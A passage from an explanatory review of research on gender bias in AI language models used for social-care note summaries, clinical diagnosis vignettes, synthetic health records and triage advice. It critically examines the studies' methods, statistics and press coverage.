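Some press coverage treated the study as a test of councils' own systems. LSE wrote in its press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), that over half of England's local authorities used language models to support social workers. It gave no source for that figure and added that it was unclear which models they used. Technology Magazine then reported, in *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*, that LSE had found systematic bias in the systems used by more than half of councils. Rickman had found the bias in Gemma, and the study does not show that any council used Gemma.

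The press release also gave the number of individual summaries, 29,616, as the number of pairs, which was 14,808. The magazine repeated this error.

More is known about Magic Notes, a tool made by the British company Beam. According to *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* by the research foundation Nesta, more than 100 UK councils were piloting it. Nesta reports that it mostly ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time, with Google's Gemini and other models for some councils. Gemini and Gemma are separate families of models, despite their similar names and shared research, so Rickman's results do not show how Gemini would perform.

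Magic Notes also does a different job from the one Rickman tested. It transcribes a recorded meeting and summarises it using the council's template, and the social worker corrects the summary before adding it to the case record. Someone who was at the meeting is better able to notice a missing illness than a manager who has never met the person. But colleagues may later rely on the saved summary, and Rickman warns that this could make a model's bias part of official records.

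Google told reporters that its teams would examine the findings, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025). Google also pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already available, Technology Magazine reports. The magazine adds that Google had never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes. These are good reasons not to assume that newer versions have the same gap, but they are not evidence that it has gone. Neither report includes a response from a council or the government.

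The government has continued to develop such tools. Its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence describes one, Minute, in *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* and reports a pilot with 22 local authorities. In July 2026, the ministry responsible for local government described another, Local Transcribe, in *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (MHCLG Digital) and named adult social care as a priority area.

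Councils usually buy AI products instead of building them, according to the Local Government Association (LGA), which represents them. In its general guide, *Responsibly buying AI*, the LGA advises councils to consider equality risks throughout a contract, including when a supplier upgrades a product. This matters because a supplier can change the model inside a tool, and Rickman got very different results from two models released in the same year.

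### Evaluations of tools in use

Later evaluations of care-note tools have mostly covered time savings, accuracy and public trust. In research that Beam commissioned, social care staff reported that Magic Notes saved time and improved their work with people. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that staff also found inaccuracies and assumptions in the summaries, some of which took a long time to correct. Nesta held discussions with 137 people, including 36 receiving social care. Among the general public, 83% felt positive about social workers using Magic Notes, but participants worried that social workers would check its output less carefully over time.

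The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, examined AI transcription tools in social work, drawing on the experience of 39 social workers in 17 local authorities. It called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch" and warned that nobody was fully assessing risks such as bias, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Councils' evaluations tended to measure efficiency more than effects on people. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the institute's Imogen Parker argues that poor review of the tools' output could have serious consequences and calls for regulation, testing and guidance.

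A social worker who reviews a summary carefully can catch a wrong name or an invented illness, but is much less likely to notice a gender gap. They see only one summary of each meeting and cannot know whether the tool would have described the same needs as more serious in a man. To find out, someone has to compare many pairs of summaries made from notes that differ only in gender. Rickman has published his code and synthetic case notes, so a council or supplier could run this comparison on the model its tool uses and repeat it after each upgrade.

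## Stereotyped patients and diagnoses in clinical test cases

Rickman's notes described real people, but researchers who test language models on diagnosis more often use vignettes, because they can control every detail. Some leave out the patient's sex and check which one the model supplies. Others state the sex and check whether changing it changes the diagnosis. A model can do badly on the first test and well on the second. For example, it might nearly always write about men when asked to describe a heart patient, yet diagnose a woman correctly when a doctor describes her symptoms.

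### The patients that models generate

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write short descriptions of patients with 18 conditions, running ten prompts 100 times each. Where it stated a gender, 97% of the patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis were women. Both diseases are more common in women, but not to that degree. For conditions that affect the sexes about equally, such as Covid-19 and colon cancer, GPT-4 described men much more often than women.

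Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment at Flinders University in Australia. They used OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that work through intermediate steps before answering. The conditions were the same, and the prompts specified a US population. From the 36,000 vignettes, they calculated for each condition:

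misrepresentation = share of women generated − share of women among real patients

A gap of more than 20 percentage points counted as significant. By that standard, o3-mini misrepresented gender in 10 of the 18 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 12, the same number as GPT-4. Two of the 18, prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, affect only one sex, so a model was unlikely to get them wrong. The median misrepresentation of women was −27 points for o3-mini and −23 for DeepSeek-R1, but individual values ranged from −47 to above +30. Both models exaggerated the share of whichever sex was in the majority. The medians are negative because men are the majority, often a narrow one, for most of the conditions.

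Other researchers have used similar prompts and published figures for individual diseases. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 15 heart and circulatory conditions (*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, 2025). Huang, Wu and colleagues tested seven open models, including Alibaba's Qwen-14B (*Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2025).

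| Condition | Women among US patients | Women among GPT-4's patients | Women among Qwen-14B's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74% | 97% | 99% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 76% | 96% | 97% |
| Hypertension | 48–51% | about 12% | 2% |

Docking and colleagues raise a possible innocent explanation for the exaggerated majorities, which is that a model picks the most typical patient each time. If 52% of people with a disease are men, "man" is the best single guess, but a model that makes that guess a thousand times will generate a thousand men. This does not explain why models also generate mostly men when there is no majority. About half of real heart failure patients are men, but 90% of GPT-4's were. Huntington's disease affects women and men equally, but 75% of Qwen-14B's patients were men.

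GPT-4o overrepresented men less than GPT-4 did in Krieger's tests. GPT-4 generated too many men for 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o did so for 11, by an average of 19 percentage points, and generated too many women for the other four. It still made 93% of its heart attack patients men, compared with 61% in reality.

### Whether reasoning helps

The Flinders results show that a model can reason step by step and still produce unrepresentative patients. Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning might cause the problem, because a model that deliberates about demographics may draw on stereotypes. In a sample of 20 reasoning traces, they found DeepSeek-R1 justifying its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without any figures. But the results do not establish that reasoning is the cause, because they did not run the same model with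 and without reasoning, and they took GPT-4's results from the earlier paper, which used slightly different prompts. The three models' scores on gender are too close to rank.

Research outside medicine is also mixed. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on pairings that contradicted a common association, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse pattern for race and gender. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, report that reasoning reduces implicit social bias in some cases but not all. In the radiology test described earlier, step-by-step instructions removed the significant differences in accuracy between groups.

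Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A radiology case gives the model evidence to reason about, but a request for "a patient with hypertension" contains no evidence about sex, so further reasoning can only draw on what the model has learned about typical patients.

### Synthetic health records

A skewed set of invented patients matters more if somebody uses it as data. Hospitals cannot freely share real records, so researchers have proposed using language models to write artificial ones for teaching and for training other models. Huang and colleagues generated 140,000 artificial records, 1,000 for each of 20 diseases from each of seven models. The models came from the Llama 2, Qwen and Yi families and are now several generations old.

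Larger models produced more complete records, but their records for a given condition tended to be more skewed toward one sex. Women made up 44% of the hypertension records from the smallest Qwen model, 5% from the middle one and 2% from the largest. Women account for 63% of major depression cases in the US, but their share of the depression records rose from 67% with the smallest model to 86% with the middle one and 99% with the largest.

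Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and bias, but they also report that the trend with model size was not statistically significant. In the Llama 2 family, the share of women among lupus patients barely changed with model size, from 93.4% to 93.7%. The smallest Qwen model also left the sex out of about a sixth of its records, which Huang and colleagues kept in the total. Women therefore seem under-represented among its lupus patients, at 77% compared with 89% in reality, but they make up 91% of the lupus records that state a sex. The small model was also not always closer to the real figures, since women made up 61% of its Covid-19 patients, compared with 45% in reality.

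If a developer trained a hypertension model on Qwen-14B's records, 17 in every 1,000 patients in the training data would be women. Such a dataset could introduce a shortage of women that the original hospital data did not have. In the chest X-ray experiments, models trained from the start on one sex did worse on the other, so a model trained on these records might do worse on women. Huang and colleagues did not train a diagnostic model on their records, so nobody has measured this effect.

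### Guessing the sex in a neutral case

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Isabel Tsintsiper and colleagues at Oxford described patients to four models and asked for each patient's sex, rather than naming a disease and asking for a patient. Clinicians wrote 50 new vignettes across 44 specialties, choosing cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. The researchers removed every reference to sex and told the models to answer "male" or "female". They ran each vignette ten times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are.

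| Model | Answered "female" | Abstained when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

These figures are for the middle temperature, 0.5, and the other temperatures gave almost the same results. The published margins of error are about four points on either side, but they count the ten answers about each vignette as independent evidence. If a model nearly always repeats its answer, the sample is effectively 50 vignettes and the margin is about 13 points. ChatGPT's lean towards women and Gemini's towards men would probably still exceed that margin, but Claude's and DeepSeek's leans might not.

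The gender the models assigned depended heavily on the specialty. All four models labelled every cardiology and urology case male and every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology case female. The paper's discussion contradicts these results by listing cardiology among the specialties often labelled female. With 50 vignettes for 44 specialties, most specialties had only one, so "every psychiatry case" may mean one patient described forty times. That would be good evidence of how the models label that vignette, but weak evidence of how they label psychiatry patients in general.

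Tsintsiper and colleagues considered whether the models were simply reflecting real disease rates. Depression and anxiety are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women, which they argue is too small a difference to produce unanimous answers. The mathematics of temperature supports them up to a point. If a model gives "female" odds of 2 to 1 at temperature 1, its odds at temperature T are:

odds = 2^(1/T)

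At 0.5 the odds are 4 to 1, so the model would answer "female" 80% of the time. The chance that four such models would all answer "female" in all ten runs is below 1 in 7,000, so the models' preference must be stronger than the disease rates alone would produce. But someone who had to guess the sex of a patient with depression, and wanted to be right as often as possible, would also say "female" every time rather than in proportion to those rates.

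The abstention test removed the pressure to guess by adding "abstain" as a third answer to the same vignettes. ChatGPT, which had leaned most towards women, then abstained every time. DeepSeek still guessed in 42% of cases, split almost evenly between female (22%) and male (20%). Claude guessed less often but less evenly, with 12% female and 4% male. The paper calls ChatGPT's answers uninformative and suggests the model was too cautious. That seems harsh, since the vignettes contained no information about sex and abstaining was correct. The results suggest that forced guesses can reveal an association that does not appear when a model can abstain.

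### When only the stated sex changes

In their last experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues put the sex back. Each model received a male and a female version of every vignette, ten times each, and listed the five most likely diagnoses in order. For each version, the researchers kept the five diagnoses with the best median rank, then compared the two lists using the Jaccard similarity:

J = number of diagnoses on both lists / number of different diagnoses on either list

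Suppose a model lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, asthma, heart failure and anaemia for a breathless man. For an identical woman, it replaces anaemia with panic disorder. The lists share four diagnoses and contain six different ones, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. If they shared only three, J would be 3/7, or 0.43. (The paper gives 0.80 as the score for four shared diagnoses, but two lists of five cannot produce that value.)

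At temperature 0.5, the average similarity ranged from 0.66 for ChatGPT to 0.78 for Gemini. In 58% to 78% of pairs, at least one diagnosis appeared on only one of the lists:

| Pairs with different diagnoses | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 54% | 66% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 62% | 58% | 74% |
| Gemini | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 78% | 90% |

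The study has no baseline for these percentages, because Tsintsiper and colleagues never compared two sets of ten runs for a patient of the same sex. Those lists would sometimes differ too. If four diagnoses always made the list and two others were equally likely to take fifth place, two sets of runs for the same man would disagree half the time without any bias. Random variation probably explains part of the measured difference, because the share of mismatched pairs was highest for every model at temperature 1.0, where the output is most random, even though the patients' sex could affect the output at every setting.

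The experiment did not measure how often the lists differ when the same case is run twice. A researcher could easily do this with the male version, then attribute to sex only the additional differences found in the male-female comparison. Without this check, the 58–78% range is an upper limit on how often sex changed the list, and the true figure could be much lower. The experiment also did not score the lists for accuracy, so it cannot show whether women or men received the worse ones.

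The paper concludes that allowing models to abstain does not remove sex differences in diagnosis, but it tested abstention and diagnosis with separate prompts. The diagnosis prompts stated the patient's sex and did not let the models abstain, so the abstention option could not have affected the diagnoses.

### Tests that account for random variation

Zack and colleagues handled this problem better in 2024. They gave 19 teaching cases to GPT-4, varying the patient's gender and race and running each version 25 times. They then tested whether its rankings of possible diagnoses differed between groups by more than they varied between runs. The rank of the correct diagnosis differed significantly by gender in four cases, but no group did consistently worse.

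The best-known example from that study is a patient who is short of breath because of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety disorder higher for women (average rank 7.5) than for men (8.6). This fits a familiar stereotype, but GPT-4 ranked the clot first for both sexes. In a separate vignette about heart tests, the difference bore more directly on a clinical decision. GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important in 58% of runs for a woman and 71% for an otherwise identical man. Cardiologists who had assessed the same vignette showed no significant gender difference on that test, though they favoured men for angiography, an X-ray of the arteries.

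Krieger and colleagues used real hospital notes from 50 patients with cardiovascular disease. They swapped the gender in each note, ran both versions through GPT-4o 100 times and recorded where the actual discharge diagnosis appeared in the model's list of ten. The ranking differed significantly between versions in 11 cases. GPT-4o ranked the diagnosis lower for the female version in eight of these and for the male version in three.

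| Discharge diagnosis | Average rank, female version | Average rank, male version |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 9.11 | 6.23 |
| Carotid artery disease | 5.66 | 4.14 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Coronary artery disease | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 1.02 | 1.43 |

A lower number means that GPT-4o placed the correct diagnosis nearer the top of its list. The aneurysm gap is large enough to matter, because a doctor might not read as far as ninth place. GPT-4o may have been allowing for men's higher risk of aneurysm, but that would not help a woman who has one. The coronary artery gap is statistically significant but trivial. For one type of heart attack, the averages were 10.91 and 10.47 on a list of ten, which implies that GPT-4o usually left out the correct diagnosis for both sexes.

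The eight-to-three split also comes from a small sample. If each of the 11 differences had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The study is therefore stronger evidence that gender can change individual diagnoses than that GPT-4o is generally worse for women with heart disease. Krieger and colleagues call their results hypothesis-generating.

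They also checked the 11 cases for anxiety and panic disorders. GPT-4o ranked these higher for women in four cases, including the atrial fibrillation case, where their average rank was 6.48 for the female version and 8.06 for the male one. The heart condition was still at or near the top of the list, as pulmonary embolism was in GPT-4's case. A ranked list also gives little indication of how soon a patient should be seen. Tests of recommended urgency measure that directly.

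### Giving the model a gender

Users can also assign the model a gender with an instruction such as "You are a female doctor". Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, tested whether this affects its answers. They gave six models 117 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with the pictures described in words, and told each model that it was a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender. Each model chose one of five diagnoses and judged whether the patient's gender was relevant to it. In a separate prompt, it judged whether the patient's gender was necessary for the diagnosis.

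The diagnoses hardly changed. Depending on the model, all three versions were right or all three were wrong in 91% to 97% of cases. This measure slightly overstates consistency, because three different wrong answers count as consistent. Judgements about whether the patient's gender was relevant were much less stable. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in all three roles in more than 90% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81% and the small Llama 3.1 8B in only 59%. Most models were more consistent when judging whether the patient's gender was necessary.

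Llama 3.1 8B labeled the patient's gender relevant more often when assigned the role of a male doctor than a female one, a statistically significant difference. Individual specialties had too few cases to interpret separately. In cardiology, for example, the rates of 31% and 23% differed by one case out of 13. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt three times to examine random variation, but their consistency rates do not correct for it, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the assigned gender.

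In one study, researchers warn that a model playing a male doctor might attribute a woman's chest pain to stress, while the same model playing a female doctor orders a full heart examination. The example is hypothetical, and their results give it little support because the assigned gender seldom affected whether the model chose the right diagnosis. They did not ask the models to recommend tests or treatment.

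## How urgently chatbots tell women and men to seek care

A chatbot can name the right illness and still give harmful advice if it understates how urgently the patient needs care. Choosing the level of urgency is a form of triage, which researchers study with gender-swap tests. One experiment found large gaps between the advice for young women and young men, while a larger one found no detectable effect of gender. Both used written cases, so they measured the chatbots' advice but not patient outcomes.

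### One headache, three models

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) gave three models the same complaint: two weeks of constant headache that painkillers did not relieve, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and occasional spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Six versions of the message ended with the patient's age (25, 38 or 65) and gender, and a seventh gave an age of 38 and no gender. Each model had to choose between the emergency room (ER), a doctor's appointment and self-care, and answered each version 30 times, for a total of 630 answers.

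| Share of answers recommending the ER | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Claude had the widest gap. It told the 25-year-old man to go to the ER in 29 of 30 answers and the 25-year-old woman in two. The gap had closed by age 65 in all three models, and by 38 in Claude. But Claude and GPT-5.4-mini told every 65-year-old to go to the ER, so the test could not detect any remaining difference in urgency at that age. The models' average severity ratings stayed between 7 and 9 out of 10 for every version of the patient, so a developer who checked only those ratings would have missed the gap in ER advice.

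Wong takes the 100% rates for a patient of unstated gender as a sign that Claude and GPT-5.4-mini default to high urgency. The evidence is weak for Claude, which also sent every 38-year-old woman and man to the ER. The experiment did not include a 25-year-old of unstated gender, so it cannot show whether Claude lowered the urgency for young women or raised it for young men.

The abstract overstates the statistical significance of Gemini's gap at age 25. It gives p-values below 0.001 for all three models at that age, but the paper's table gives 0.011 for Gemini. That is still below the paper's threshold of 0.0167, which corrects for three comparisons. But the table contains nine comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.0056, so the Gemini result would no longer be significant. The gaps for Claude and GPT-5.4-mini at that age would be significant at either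 threshold.

Statistical significance also means less here than it would with 30 different patients, because Wong tested only one set of symptoms. The low temperature, 0.3, may have widened the gaps too. If the recommendation were a single choice, Claude's odds of sending the young man to the ER would fall from 29:1 to about 2.7:1 at a temperature of 1, which is a 73% chance. The same calculation gives 31% for the young woman, so the gap would be about 42 percentage points instead of 90. This is only a rough guide, because the models also produced a diagnosis, which could influence the recommendation.

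### Does the diagnosis explain the gap?

Wong proposes that the models settle on idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a diagnosis that is common in young women, and then treat it as less urgent. IIH is raised pressure in the skull with no identifiable cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. The main alternative diagnosis is a mass, such as a tumour.

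An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose IIH and a mass are the only possible causes and are equally likely in a young man with these symptoms. If IIH is eight times as common in young women and masses are equally common in both sexes, the chance of a mass is 1 in 2 for the man and 1 in 9 for the woman. A model would be right to put IIH first for her. But IIH can cause permanent vision loss, so both diagnoses need urgent investigation. Wong argues that urgency should therefore depend on the symptoms, not the most likely diagnosis.

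The paper's detailed figures for Gemini support only part of this explanation. These are the numbers of answers out of 30:

| Patient | Diagnosed IIH | Mentioned a mass | Recommended the ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 30 | 26 | 0 |
| Man, 25 | 23 | 29 | 7 |
| Woman, 38 | 30 | 26 | 0 |
| Man, 38 | 8 | 30 | 10 |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 28 | 28 | 5 |
| Woman, 65 | 0 | 22 | 27 |
| Man, 65 | 0 | 29 | 27 |

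Gemini diagnosed IIH more often in the younger women than in the younger men and sent fewer of them to the ER, as the explanation predicts. But it mentioned a mass in 26 of its 30 answers about the 25-year-old woman and never sent her to the ER. For the man of the same age, it mentioned a mass in 29 answers and recommended the ER in only seven. Gemini could therefore mention a mass without treating the case as an emergency. The counts of mass mentions come from a search for words such as "tumor" in the diagnosis, so they don't measure how likely Gemini rated a mass to be.

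Gemini gave the 38-year-old man a diagnosis other than IIH in 22 answers but sent him to the ER in only 10. Age must also affect its advice apart from the IIH diagnosis, because Gemini sent the 65-year-old man to the ER in 27 answers, usually with the same general diagnosis of raised pressure.

The other two models raise similar problems. Claude diagnosed IIH in 26 of 30 answers about the 38-year-old woman, yet recommended the ER every time. For the 25-year-old man, it listed a mass in 29 answers and recommended the ER in 29, which fits the explanation well. But the paper does not report how often Claude listed a mass for the 25-year-old woman, which the argument needs for comparison.

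GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a mass in 10 answers about the man and in none about the 25-year-old woman. It referred him to the ER in 20 answers, at least half of which didn't mention a mass. It did not refer her to the ER in 28 answers and diagnosed IIH in only 20, so at least eight answers gave her neither an IIH diagnosis nor an ER referral.

The diagnosis probably contributes to the gap, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the patient's stated gender. A researcher could separate them by giving the models the same diagnosis for both patients, or by asking only about urgency. If the gap disappeared when the diagnosis was the same, the case that differences in diagnosis explain it would be much stronger.

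Wong also had no clinicians judge the case, so the study cannot show which patient received the better advice. If everyone with these symptoms should go to the ER, all three models gave the young woman the wrong advice, and Gemini also gave the young man the wrong advice in 23 of 30 answers. If a prompt appointment is enough, Claude sent young men to the ER unnecessarily. Many answers that recommended an appointment for a woman also called for "urgent evaluation", but the three options did not separate these from other appointment recommendations.

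### No detectable gap in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, in January 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested the service within days of its launch. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The test used 30 medical scenarios, each written once with test results and examination findings and once without. The researchers gave the service 16 versions of each of these 60 vignettes, varying the patient's gender and race, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

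For each of the resulting 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the ER immediately. Three physicians had independently chosen the correct level using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The paper's supplement gives the results by gender:

| Outcome | Women | Men | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
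|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency too low, in clear urgent or emergency cases | 19 of 112 | 16 of 112 | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) |
| Advice shifted up or down, in borderline cases | 22 of 240 | 18 of 240 | 1.38 (0.63 to 3.06) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and both intervals include 1, so neither result is significant. But the intervals also include large effects. Ramaswamy and colleagues estimate that the difference in missed urgency between Black and white patients could be anywhere from about −8 to +14 percentage points. The counts for women and men are the same as those for Black and white patients, so a similar range applies. The test therefore found no evidence of a gender gap, but it did not show that women and men receive equal advice.

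The uncertainty is wide because the missed urgency came from very few cases. Of the 35 responses that set the urgency too low, 28 concerned an asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, so that case could show little difference between women and men. One of the paper's peer reviewers argued in the published review file that if the 16 variations hardly change the output, the researchers have not really tested the system 960 times.

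The design could still detect a large and consistent effect. When friends or family played down the symptoms, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 borderline responses, significantly more than the 8 of 240 without such a statement. A gender effect that size would probably have been visible. The more serious finding for patients of either sex was that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 52% of its responses to the two clear emergency scenarios in the main test. It made no such mistakes in a supplementary test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis.

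### How both results can hold

A model can have a large gender gap on one set of symptoms and almost none on average. The comparison of missed urgency in ChatGPT Health covered seven scenarios. If one scenario had a gap of 60 percentage points, as GPT-5.4-mini did at age 25, and the other six had none, the average gap would be under 9 points, which the study could not rule out.

None of the scenarios matched the headache in Wong's experiment. The closest was a new daily headache that the physicians considered a tension headache, for which the ER was not an acceptable answer. A model's estimate of how likely IIH is would matter much less there. If Wong's explanation is right, gaps should be largest where the most likely diagnosis is far more common in one sex and seems less urgent than the alternatives. Future tests could use such cases, including some in which the likely diagnosis is more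 common in men.

The answer options also differed. Ramaswamy and colleagues let ChatGPT Health recommend seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, while the models in Wong's experiment had only "doctor appointment" between self-care and the ER. The systems differed too. The supplement lists a reasoning version of GPT-5 mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the service may have protections against bias that ordinary models lack. Testing Wong's headache case on ChatGPT Health, and the 60 vignettes on Wong's three models, would help separate the effects of the case from those of the system.

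### Gender cues and writing style

The way patients write can also reveal their gender. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They used invented messages from cancer patients and real health questions from Reddit, after removing cases in which gender was medically relevant. They changed the text in nine ways, such as swapping the gender, removing it, adding hesitant words like "maybe", or adding exclamations and intensifiers like "wow" and "really". Earlier research had associated both hesitant and colourful language with female writers.

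Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, answered the original and altered messages three times each. Another step extracted whether the model had recommended managing the problem at home, visiting a clinician, or using a medical resource such as a laboratory test. The researchers compared the changes in advice with those that occurred when they simply asked the original question again. This removes random variation, which the comparison of diagnosis lists for women and men had failed to do. The table gives the results for advice about managing at home, in percentage points above that baseline:

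| Change to the message | Advice changed | Moved towards home care | Wrongly moved towards home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The last column uses only cases with a clinician's answer for comparison. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9% increase in recommendations to manage at home. In the paper, that range is the increase in how often advice changed, in either direction. Advice to manage at home rose by about 5%.

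Swapping gender changed the advice, but the table cannot show whether women or men fared worse, because it combines women's messages rewritten as men's with men's rewritten as women's. Gourabathina and colleagues separately compared patients who were originally female with those who were originally male. After the researchers inserted extra spaces into the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. With most kinds of change to the messages, the models were also more likely to stop recommending a clinic visit for women than for men, including for women whom clinicians thought should have one. Advice about managing at home often varied more for men, but the models more often wrongly switched to recommending home care for women.

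These comparisons involve different women and men with different illnesses. If more of the women's messages were borderline cases, any change to the messages would alter the advice to women more often, even if the model ignored gender. The results are therefore weaker evidence of unequal treatment than different advice for two versions of a message that differ only in the patient's gender. The researchers also used a small Llama model to write some of the changes and interpret the answers, although they checked its work by hand.

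In another test, Gourabathina and colleagues removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The best model was right only 55% of the time, but the models' advice still differed between patients they guessed were female and those they guessed were male. GPT-4, for example, recommended no urgent action for any cancer patient it guessed was female. The models may give less urgent advice when they assume the patient is a woman, or they may tend to guess "female" when a case seems mild. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

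*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and compared them with answers from five models on the same three questions. The correct answer for each case was the majority view of three physicians who had read the unaltered text. Swapping or removing gender lowered the physicians' accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any question. The models' average losses ranged from 2.2 points for Llama 3.3 to 15.0 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with Qwen2.5 losing 10.4. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had similarly reported that changes in gender and style affected models more than human annotators.

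A model can be more sensitive to gender without being biased against women. The DeepSeek model lost more than 12 points with every kind of change, including changes of tone, so it seems to have been fragile in general. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting the message often strengthened that tendency, whereas the 2025 experiments had found a shift towards less care. The two projects used different models and methods, but the disagreement suggests that rewriting a message can shift advice towards either more care or less. The follow-up's main results also do not separate women from men, so they cannot show which group loses more.

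### Symptom checkers and heart attacks

Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, tested dedicated symptom checkers rather than general chatbots. In March 2026 they gave Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI two invented patients, John and Jane, both in their forties. Two of the four vignettes described acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. In one, the patient had the familiar chest pressure spreading down the left arm. In the other, the patient had fatigue, an aching jaw, upper back pain, nausea and breathlessness but no chest pain, a pattern more common in women than in men.

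| Symptom checker and measure | Chest pressure: John | Chest pressure: Jane | No chest pain: John | No chest pain: Jane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel, rank of heart attack | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| Docus, probability of acute coronary syndrome | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Ada, probability of heart attack | 5 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 6 in 100 | 3 in 100 |

Isabel ranked heart attack lower for Jane than for John in the first vignette but higher in the second. In the second, it ranked a torn coronary artery and an aortic aneurysm above heart attack for John. These are also dangerous, so a lower rank for heart attack does not necessarily mean less urgent advice. In the pulmonary embolism vignette, Docus ranked the correct diagnosis first for Jane and second for John, while Ada ranked it first for John and third for Jane.

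Docus showed the clearest difference in urgency, in the case without chest pain. Its report called immediate medical attention "crucial" for John but prompt evaluation "important" for Jane. It also explained that such symptoms were especially typical of men in his report and of women in hers, yet it gave Jane the lower probability. That explanation cannot reliably account for how Docus reached both estimates.

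A lower probability of heart attack for a woman could be correct if heart attacks are less common in women than in men with the same symptoms. Whether she needs emergency care is a separate question. Khan and Paasche-Orlow argue that the answer should depend on her absolute risk, not on how that risk compares with a man's. Ada partly separated probability from urgency, attaching the same advice to seek emergency care to a heart attack diagnosis in both reports while giving Jane half of John's probability. But the diagnosis was lower on Jane's list, and the study did not test whether users would notice it there.

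Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered each case only once per patient and always tested John first. Random variation or the order of testing could explain some of the differences, especially in the conversational systems. John's and Jane's interviews were also not always identical. In the panic attack vignette, Ada recorded a detailed description of chest pain for Jane but not for John. Khan and Paasche-Orlow regard the results as hypotheses for larger tests, not as proof of systematic bias.

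### What a women's health benchmark measures

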